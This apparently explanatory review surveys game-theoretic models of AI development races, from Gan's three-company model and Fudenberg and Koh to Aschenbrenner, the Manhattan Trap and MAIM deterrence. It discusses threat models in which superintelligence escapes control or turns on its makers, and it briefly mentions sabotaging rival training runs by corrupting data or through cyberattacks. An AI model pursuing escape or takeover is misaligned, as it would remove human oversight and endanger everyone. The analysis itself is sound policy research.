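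With these numbers, the change comes when the expected loss reaches 2, the extra value a country expects from accelerating alone. A 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −20 would be enough. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incentives will continue to favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the danger.

In "AI Is Not an Arms Race", a 2023 essay for TIME, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the field's future, argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he would be more careful than Bob, who might go first.

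*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a game in which two players can each pay 1 to build AI. A player that builds alone takes 10 from the other, unless the AI destroys everything, in which case both lose 10. At a 50% chance of destruction, each player does best by doing whatever the other does. Building alone is worth −1 on average, compared with 0 if neither builds. If the other numbers stay the same, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45%. Above 90%, a player should not build even if the other does.

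The 45% threshold depends on Grace's numbers, which make destruction no worse than losing to a rival. It seems to favour those who see an arms race, since few people think destruction is that likely, but it falls quickly if destruction is worse than losing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, puts the threshold at 10% for someone who thinks destruction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. A reader of the post objected that some decision-makers may value winning much more, for example because they hope AI will save them from dying of old age.

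A lead can also make agreement harder. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing country wins. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, each country prefers to do what the other does.

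Now suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, and one country would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. The leader then prefers to pause whatever the follower does, because it will probably win anyway. The follower prefers to race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A large lead makes the leader more careful, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but here the follower may still win and cause the catastrophe.

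The two sides also disagree about how much danger an extra competitor adds. In the RAND game, a country that accelerates after its rival has done so adds no danger, so accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates. Suppose instead that the danger lowers each country's payoff by 3 when one country accelerates and by 6 when both do. Each country then gets 0 if both accelerate, so a country facing an accelerating rival does better by holding back and getting 1. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the limits of their model.

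Safety research may also help whoever wins. In one of Grace's examples, a player should put everything into safety even though its opponent puts everything into speed and will certainly win. Half of the player's safety work also protects the opponent's AI, and the player values that more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter more to the outcome, because safety is then a public good and each side has a reason to leave it to the other.

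None of these games can show whether a race is under way. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace separates whether people are racing from whether racing is in their interest. She imagines cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. The cities are certainly racing, but this may be a mistake for all of them. If it is, they could stop without giving up anything they would want to keep, whereas competitors in a real prisoner's dilemma need an enforceable agreement.

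### Time, repeated choices and different beliefs

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once. Real developers choose again with every new AI system and can respond to what their rivals have done. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two firms that can change speed at any moment, and finds that under some conditions both racing and deliberately slowing down can be stable.

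Abraham and colleagues extended their game by supposing that AGI may arrive in any round and that countries earn something until it does. When the cost of acceleration is 1, a country gains 1 by being the only one to accelerate. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is still stable as long as a country earns at least 0.11 more per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer.

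AI companies probably earn more by accelerating, since customers pay for the newest model. This could undermine restraint even in the coordination game. With a cost of 3 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, restraint fails if accelerating alone earns more than 0.11 extra per round. In the RAND model, countries decide how fast development goes, but in the United States companies make most of those decisions.

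Facing the same choice repeatedly can also help, because each country can then punish the other for cheating. Each can promise to hold back for as long as the other does, and to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This works only if cheating is visible and AGI is unlikely to arrive before the punishment takes effect.

Both models also assume that everyone agrees about the danger. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but in their two-team case the follower's enmity limits how careful the leader can be. If the leader alone comes to believe that a disaster would be terrible, it cannot become more careful without losing the race, because the follower is as willing to take risks as before.

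The RAND game has a similar problem. Suppose one country puts the downside of acceleration at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. If the more worried country knows this, it accelerates too, because by its own estimate accelerating has a payoff of 3 and holding back has a payoff of only 1. Both countries will also accelerate if both put the downside at 3 but each believes the other puts it at 1.

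## What happens when all share the risk of catastrophe

If a catastrophe would ruin every competitor, each has a reason to slow down. That reason is stronger the more one competitor's restraint reduces the danger. Suppose a company values winning at 100, a rival's safe victory at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. It has a 50% chance of winning if it races and a 20% chance if it holds back. Without any danger, racing would be worth 70 on average and holding back would be worth 52. The table multiplies these values by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

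| Danger if the company races | Danger if it holds back | Value of racing | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 28 | 21 |
| 30% | 15% | 49 | 44 |
| 60% | 30% | 28 | 36 |

In the first row, a rival takes the same risks whatever the company does, so the company would only lose a chance of winning by holding back. Racing would still be the better choice if the danger were 99%. In the other rows, holding back halves the danger, and the company races when the danger is 30% but holds back when it is 60%.

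*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race like the one in the first row. Whoever builds AGI second gets almost nothing and still suffers the catastrophe if the winner's AI goes wrong, so waiting protects nobody. Even a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not slow this race, because the winner would still take everything. But in the game by Abraham and colleagues, a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. The results differ partly because Abraham and colleagues let both sides choose whether to start racing, while the other model begins with the race under way and assumes the rival will accelerate. In practice, a rival may be months behind or may slow down in response. One company's restraint then removes some of the danger, so the size of the danger again matters to its decision.

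### A model with three companies

The economist Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models a case in which three equal companies share a danger and each company's restraint removes part of it. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company divides its compute among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Each company chooses a fixed share for capability research, and its total compute doubles every six months regardless of that choice. Because of this growth, a company that halves its research share from 50% to 25% finishes only four months later, after 22 months instead of 18.

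The danger in any month is

(danger of running the current AI + danger of each step forward × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both dangers inside the brackets grow with capability. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. A slower company therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger of that level. In Gan's main scenario the extra knowledge matters more.

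Progress speeds up, so a company at full speed needs 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and three for the second. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in those last three months.

A catastrophe at any company destroys all three. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps its business, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as one company's business. Finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

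### Why each company counts only part of the danger

Suppose all three companies are racing and one considers finishing a month later. Its slower research would reduce the total danger enough to raise its own expected payoff by 2.75%. But it would lose 0.25% by waiting another month for its money and about 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the prize. The gain roughly equals the losses, so the company has no reason to slow down.

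Its two rivals would also each gain 2.75% from the lower danger and have better odds of winning, but the company ignores benefits to others. If all three agreed to finish a month later, each would gain 8.25% from the lower danger and lose only the 0.25%, because nobody's odds of winning would change. All three would therefore welcome a rule requiring the delay, even though none would delay alone.

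Gan expresses this as the amount by which a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. The danger here is a cumulative one, in which 0.01 is roughly a one-point chance of catastrophe when the total is small. For a racing company, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ a measure of how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, a κ of 7.5% and a prize worth half of the total, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25% a month. Under a common rule the requirement is only r, or 0.25%, which is 33 times lower.

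### Racing compared with a common rule

In Gan's main scenario, this difference in incentives leads to very different speeds. The common rule sets the same research share for every company and maximises their joint payoff.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
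| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% in the first row are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative targets, not estimates. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then chose the value of κ that makes this their best choice. The model therefore shows how much a head start would have to matter for companies to race this fast, and how far a common rule would then slow them, but it cannot show that they would do so.

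Under the 69-month rule, the chance of catastrophe is 5.8%. It falls to 4.1% if every company must also put a quarter of its compute into safety. The fair comparison for the 4.1% is the 54% chance of catastrophe in a race with the same safety requirement, not the 75% in the table.

A rule that allows only 0.06% of compute for capability research is close to a ban. The companies still finish because compute keeps doubling for 69 months, growing almost 2,900-fold. By the end, 0.06% of it exceeds a company's entire initial stock. Investors might not fund that growth while capability hardly improves. The rule that adds at most a year is easier to imagine, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 47%; most of the benefit comes from a delay of several years.

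The common rule is the best one for the companies rather than for everyone. Gan leaves out customers' gains from better AI, which would favour more speed, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry, which would favour more delay.

The share of the extra danger that comes from the prize depends on which cause is removed first. If a lottery decides the winner, so that speed no longer helps, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the companies still compete for the prize but each takes full account of the danger that its own research adds, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and only the remaining 39% of the gap is due to the prize. The average of the two estimates is 65%. The two causes reinforce each other because a company that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives triple weight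 to every advantage of speed, including the prize.

### A lower risk, and where the model fails to fit

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Samotsvety Forecasting gave that figure in 2022 for the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, a fall of 21 percentage points rather than the earlier 69. The prize accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so most of it now comes from companies ignoring the danger they impose on one another.

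Surveys of AI researchers give even lower figures, with medians of 5 to 10%. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes the model match the assumed 50% share of compute for research. At 10%, for example, a month's delay by everyone reduces the danger by 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that a company would require even if there were no prize to win. Companies would then put more than half of their compute into research even without a contest. The survey figures are not directly comparable, because they cover every way AI might develop, while Gan assumes a takeoff at full speed. But in this model, companies that put the danger at 5 or 10% would hardly slow down because of it.

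The model also fails to fit if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so each extra month at a given level of capability is more dangerous and delay is less attractive. With a nine-month period, a company whose rivals put half of their compute into research does better by either almost stopping or going as fast as it can. The companies would still race, however. If κ keeps its original value, they put 95% of their compute into research, the most the model allows, and finish in seven months with a 77% chance of catastrophe.

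A fit is also impossible when waiting achieves too little. This is the case if almost all of the danger (more than about 79%) comes from using powerful AI rather than from training stronger AI, or if a year's pause at the start would still leave more than a 49% chance of catastrophe, compared with 40% in the main scenario.

The case for delay therefore depends on safety researchers using the extra time well. If their research produced nothing useful, a slower company would only spend longer exposed to dangerous AI, and in Gan's calculations neither racing companies nor companies under a common rule would slow down. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about how fast to go because they expect different things from safety research.

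### Audits and restraint by one company

Six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by finishing sooner.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. If every company had to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Racing companies would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most that the safety requirement allows, and take the extra compute from customers. Companies also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. If it yielded a quarter more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% once companies sped up. In Gan's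 examples, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of such reductions in risk.

The conclusion that audits do not affect speed follows almost directly from how the model works. Its companies choose their research share freely, and an auditor cannot delay an AI system that looks unsafe. A real auditor's report might delay a release if a board, a regulator or an insurer acted on it. The result applies to audits that leave the decision about speed entirely to the company.

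Restraint by one company reduces the risk somewhat. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, because one competitor for the prize has almost dropped out. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve, slightly less than the company's one-third share of the industry. If the company cuts its research share only to 5%, the chance falls to 65%, compared with 40% if all three made the same cut.

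These gains also depend on the size of the prize. If it were smaller relative to the companies' existing businesses, rivals would respond to a small cut by speeding up. A company that slowed down voluntarily would also always be tempted to speed up again, because it would expect to lose more from the delay than it gained.

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows the companies as much as a common rule, in which every company publishes its discoveries about capability immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each company's research would move all three towards the danger together, so no company would have a private reason to hurry. In practice, companies fall short of this because they release models late, keep some work to themselves, and cannot stop foreign rivals from using what they publish.

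### When the danger is high enough to end a race

The companies in Gan's model choose a speed once and cannot react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than AI can, and a catastrophe is possible only while the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety research. Pacing here means developing AI no faster than safety research allows.

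A numerical example shows how the danger affects the companies' choice. Suppose that at full speed a company's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, equal progress by its rival lowers them by 10%, and safety research advances half as fast as AI can. Suppose also that the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Each company's profits then grow by 10% a year if both race, and by 5% if both keep to the pace of safety research.

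If the danger is below 5% a year, both companies do better by racing, and they cannot sustain pacing. If it is above 10%, racing forever is no longer stable. A leader that slows to the pace of safety research gives up half of the 20% growth from its own progress, but avoiding the danger is worth more than that, so the leader gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival keeps racing. Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both stable. The companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about alone, because a company that slows down against a determined racer just loses its lead.

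Industry leaders have described their position in ways that fit this middle range. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

The thresholds rise with the profits at stake. If a year of progress at full speed doubled a company's profits, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the company would keep racing against a rival that was also racing until the danger reached about 29% a year. Companies in a fast-growing industry may therefore tolerate a danger that those in a mature one would not. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits as the cost of a catastrophe, so executives who also care about their own lives,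 or anyone else's, would slow down sooner.

High danger also has to come early enough. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, safety would need a long pause to catch up, and the companies would remain exposed throughout, so they may prefer to keep racing. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. In the first example, both outcomes are stable when the danger is 7% a year. If safety research advanced 70% as fast as AI can, instead of half as fast, the upper threshold would fall from 10% to 6%, and racing forever would no longer be stable. But if the danger starts at zero and grows in proportion to AI's lead over safety, a race can remain stable even when safety research is almost as fast as AI development.

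Secrecy undermines pacing because a company whose rivals see its progress only when it releases a model can speed up and build a lead before they respond. If there is a six-month delay between development and release, and safety research advances at half of full speed, a company that broke an agreement would be three months ahead when its rival found out. Pacing survives in the middle range of danger only if this delay is short, but above the upper threshold it survives any delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

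Fudenberg and Koh also study companies that cannot restart after stopping. In this version, the danger comes only from developing stronger AI, so it ends when both companies stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the danger outweighs the extra profit from going further. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, they may race until a catastrophe is certain.

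Trust can matter more than fast detection. In one of their numerical examples, a race would end in catastrophe after only one period, on average. Two companies that knew each other to be rational would race until the catastrophe only if each took more than 15 periods, on average, to notice that the other had stopped. The result changes if each would need two periods to notice a stop but fears that the other might be a fanatic who never stops. According to their formulas, both then race until the catastrophe if each thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%. Between about 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or race until the catastrophe. Above about 17%, a permanent race between two rational companies becomes steadily less likely as trust grows.

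These thresholds are low only because the danger is so extreme. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can even do harm, because it gives each company a reason to wait until it sees the other stop.

### The number of competitors

Adding competitors makes a race more dangerous in most of these models. In Gan's scenario, two racing companies put 11% of their compute into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four or five companies, the share of compute rises to 95% and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. Each newcomer is another rival to beat, and each company becomes responsible for a smaller part of the danger.

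Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves the chance of reaching AGI first. When more companies share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. In Gan's model, each new company brings its own compute, so the two papers suggest that the result does not depend on whether newcomers add resources.

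Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies above which all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that the catastrophe would affect the companies whether or not they were in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same reasoning applies in the first row of the opening table. It could explain why executives warn about AI while they spend billions on it, and why some ask for regulation that would also bind their rivals.

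The critical number also determines whether limiting the companies' resources helps. More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner. They also make AGI safer when there are fewer companies than the critical number, because companies spend some of the resources on safety, but more dangerous when there are more. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few companies. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Such a policy would have to include foreign companies, since a merger of American ones would not reduce the number in China.

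Restraint by one company has better results in this model than in Gan's. If a company can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's scenario, rivals also slow down when one company almost stops, but that company gives up most of its chance of winning.

Other assumptions can reverse the effect of extra competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who would all perish if any of them crossed a danger threshold whose position nobody knows. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. A year later, Polborn and two other economists found the opposite with a different model. The effect of extra competitors depends on whether a catastrophe is determined by how well each company has prepared or by how far the most daring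 one goes.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can even delay a release, because companies may wait to learn from a rival's experience whether a technology is safe. But they find that premature release becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more alike. The leading AI companies all train the same kind of general-purpose model.

### An experiment with people

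All these models assume that competitors calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people chose between safe and unsafe development when they could see the danger and their rival's moves. The main analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. The average race lasted between nine and ten rounds.

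Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, perhaps partly because they could limit their own risk. The chance of a setback grew with their share of unsafe choices, so someone who chose the unsafe option half the time faced a 45% chance in the 90% group and a 30% chance in the 60% group. That 15-point difference is half the difference between the maximums.

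Participants' general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict how they played, but their opponent's behaviour did. If the opponent had just chosen the unsafe option, the odds that a participant would choose it were about 1.8 times as high, after allowing for that participant's first move. Someone who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would choose it about 65% of the time. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

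The evidence that falling behind led people to take risks, the effect that gave the paper its title, is weaker than the evidence that they copied their opponent's risk-taking. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, a result that only just passes the usual statistical test. Without an adjustment for first moves, the estimate is 21% and could easily be due to chance. For participants who had just made an unsafe choice while their opponent played safe, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice.

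Participants bore all the losses from their own risks, which in theory should have made them more careful than the companies in these models. In a closer test of how people treat a shared catastrophe, every unsafe choice would raise the chance that both players lose everything, and the experimenters would vary how much one player's restraint could reduce that chance.

The participants also faced a much simpler decision than executives and officials do. They played one opponent for a few rounds, saw every move, and risked a setback in a game. The head of an AI company has several rivals, cannot see their unreleased models, and answers to investors and a board. Officials have advisers, months to deliberate and the power to bind others by law, none of which the participants had. The statistical analysis accounts for age, sex and nationality, but not for experience in running an organisation.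 Leaders may also match a rival's last move, because it is a simple response, and the companies' own safety policies contain versions of it, but the size of the effect is unlikely to carry over.

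## Whether knowing the stakes is a reason to race or to stop

Several writers on AI and national security expect superintelligence to give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over other states, and they think it could escape human control. But they disagree about whether the United States should try to build it first, agree with China that neither will build it, or threaten to wreck any attempt.

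### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in June 2024, in *Situational Awareness*. His argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, even over a state with nuclear weapons.
2. China can compete, by building data centres and power stations faster than the United States and by stealing American methods.
3. A dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently, because robot police and soldiers never rebel.
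4. No treaty would hold, because a country that secretly broke it could gain an overwhelming lead within months.
5. A country that is well ahead can afford to slow down at the most dangerous moments and make its AI safe.

He concludes that the United States and its democratic allies must build superintelligence first, and by a wide margin.

Aschenbrenner supports the fourth premise by comparing two kinds of arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither side could overwhelm the other by cheating and building more. If they had agreed to keep none, a side that cheated and built a few would have had a huge advantage. He thinks an agreement to stop short of superintelligence would be unstable in the same way.

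The fifth premise matters most, because Aschenbrenner accepts that racing is dangerous. He thinks the leader may have to delay by six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute to safety research. A two-year lead would allow this, he argues, but with a two-month lead "we have no margin at all for safety".

### Whether a leader would spend its lead

The measured American lead over China is about four to eight months. A six-month delay would leave the United States somewhere between two months ahead and two months behind. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs a longer lead than the United States seems to have. He wants to lengthen that lead partly by protecting American laboratories from spies. That would help even if no one in America worked faster, so a person could support it and still reject racing.

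The leading American developers are also roughly level, so no one company could use a national lead to slow down without falling behind the others. Someone would have to slow them all down together. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of the work eventually, which would give it that power.

Washington might not want to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. When Trump called off his order on early access to AI models, he treated America's lead as a reason to avoid a precaution rather than as a margin that allowed for one.

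Aschenbrenner's first premise also makes the fifth harder to satisfy. He thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion. If a leader believes this and is eight months ahead, each month it spends on safety gives up an eighth of its protection against permanent defeat. It also cannot see its rivals' secret models, so it would probably keep some of its lead in reserve.

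The plan ends with a deal. Once the United States is clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. But China would have the least reason to hold back from attacking once it was sure of defeat. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger in a note, where he writes that states will have a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gains a permanent lead. An earlier offer would reduce the danger, but he thinks no agreement would hold while the outcome is still in doubt.

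### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it. They also assume that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. They conclude that a race is disastrous even for the likely winner, because that state would have to survive a possible war, then keep control of its AI, and then keep its political system intact.

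War is likely because a nuclear-armed state that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished. Calls by Amodei and others for democracies to gain military superiority through AI make that fear more reasonable. Katzke and Futerman consider ways the United States could race without risking war and reject each one. If China did not understand what was coming, it would not be racing, and America would have no need to hurry. A project of the necessary size would be almost impossible to hide. If China held off attacking because it expected to win, the race would have to be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. If China can steal the American work, racing gains the United States little, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

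The case where China is unaware of the stakes is less clear than they suggest. Aschenbrenner expects China to wake up late, so he can argue that America should hurry now and be far ahead when it does. That answers their claim that there would be no reason to race, but the danger of war would only come later, when Chinese leaders discovered how far behind China was.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the first premise makes losing control of superintelligence more likely and more harmful, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. An AI that could defeat every army would be extremely dangerous if it turned against its makers. It would also have to improve very fast to gain such an advantage before anyone caught up, so methods that controlled one version might fail on the next.

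Their third danger is that the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. A hurried and secret project would also leave Congress and the public little chance to set limits. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would make Chinese dictatorship permanent, and Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to the US government.

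All this shows that racing is dangerous, but not that it is more dangerous than letting a rival win. They concede this with an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad. Building is then the better choice, unless something such as an agreement with inspections brings the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

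### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, also called a coordination game or stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. When the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). A country should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even poor inspections might provide enough assurance.

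That figure is low because Katzke and Futerman value racing alone at only 2, since they think even an unopposed racer could start a war or lose control of its AI. If the value were 9, the chance would have to be better than one in two. People who think AI is easy to control would set the value higher and would demand much stricter inspections.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' view and change one payoff at a time until they arrive at a similar game. The last column of the table follows from their numbers.

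| What changes | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | When holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the racers' view) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| A race is more dangerous than racers think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Coming first may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never, though it is as good if the rival is certain to hold back |
| Cooperation makes restraint more valuable | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | If the rival's chance of holding back is above one in three |

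Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so one in three is not an estimate. The order still shows that a dangerous race and an uncertain prize do not by themselves give either country a reason to stop. Their case succeeds only in the last row, which assumes that countries can cooperate and would gain a lot from it, for example through shared safety rules and joint research.

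They think a race is so dangerous because solving alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) would remove only one of five threats. The others are people misusing obedient AI to seize power, preventive war, a series of shocks that breaks down society, and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. Treaties, laws and institutions take time to develop, and faster AI research does little to speed them up.

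Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. This is a reasonable point, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research also tests for danger, which is of little use if nobody can stop when a test goes badly.

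They do not say what a country should do if its rival will race regardless. They consider that situation unrealistic, because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. This is a claim about how governments behave, and the argument holds only if it is true of China.

### Three dangers of provoking a race

In October 2026, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum returned to the subject with Matthew Rendall. They name three dangers of a race: the United States might lose it, it might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of AI altogether. The first is easy to overlook. If American policy pushes China into a race it has not yet joined, the United States could lose that race.

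They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that China would attack first. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more plausible if one side could see the other's AI going through an intelligence explosion. Officials who don't take superintelligence seriously are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

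Rendall and colleagues also argue that if a country learns how to align superintelligence, it should share the method, even without a treaty, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods would reduce the risk of an accident, but it would not stop a government from using an obedient superintelligence against its neighbours.

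### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject both an American bid for sole control of superintelligence and a voluntary halt. They still want America to compete in chips, drones and the use of AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang, of Scale AI, had published his "AI War" advertisement less than two months before the paper.

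Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it, and that major powers can disable one another's AI projects fairly easily. A state that tries to gain a monopoly must therefore expect others to sabotage it, which gives it a reason not to try. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Katzke and Futerman treat the threat of a preventive attack as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to use that threat to deter states from racing.

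An attacker could begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage. An insider might corrupt the training data, or hackers might spoil a training run, and engineers could mistake the disappointing results for bad luck. More open measures include cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, missile strikes, and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still attack the facility.

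They propose several measures to stop sabotage from turning into war. States would tell each other which projects they would attack and how, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

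The threat of force is meant to make agreements credible. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of superintelligence, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called in 2023 for an international ban whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

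### Whether states could see the danger in time

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps. Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Companies are approaching that threshold gradually. By August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were doing several times as much work as its human researchers. A Chinese analyst would have to distinguish a laboratory where people still make a few decisions from one where they make none.

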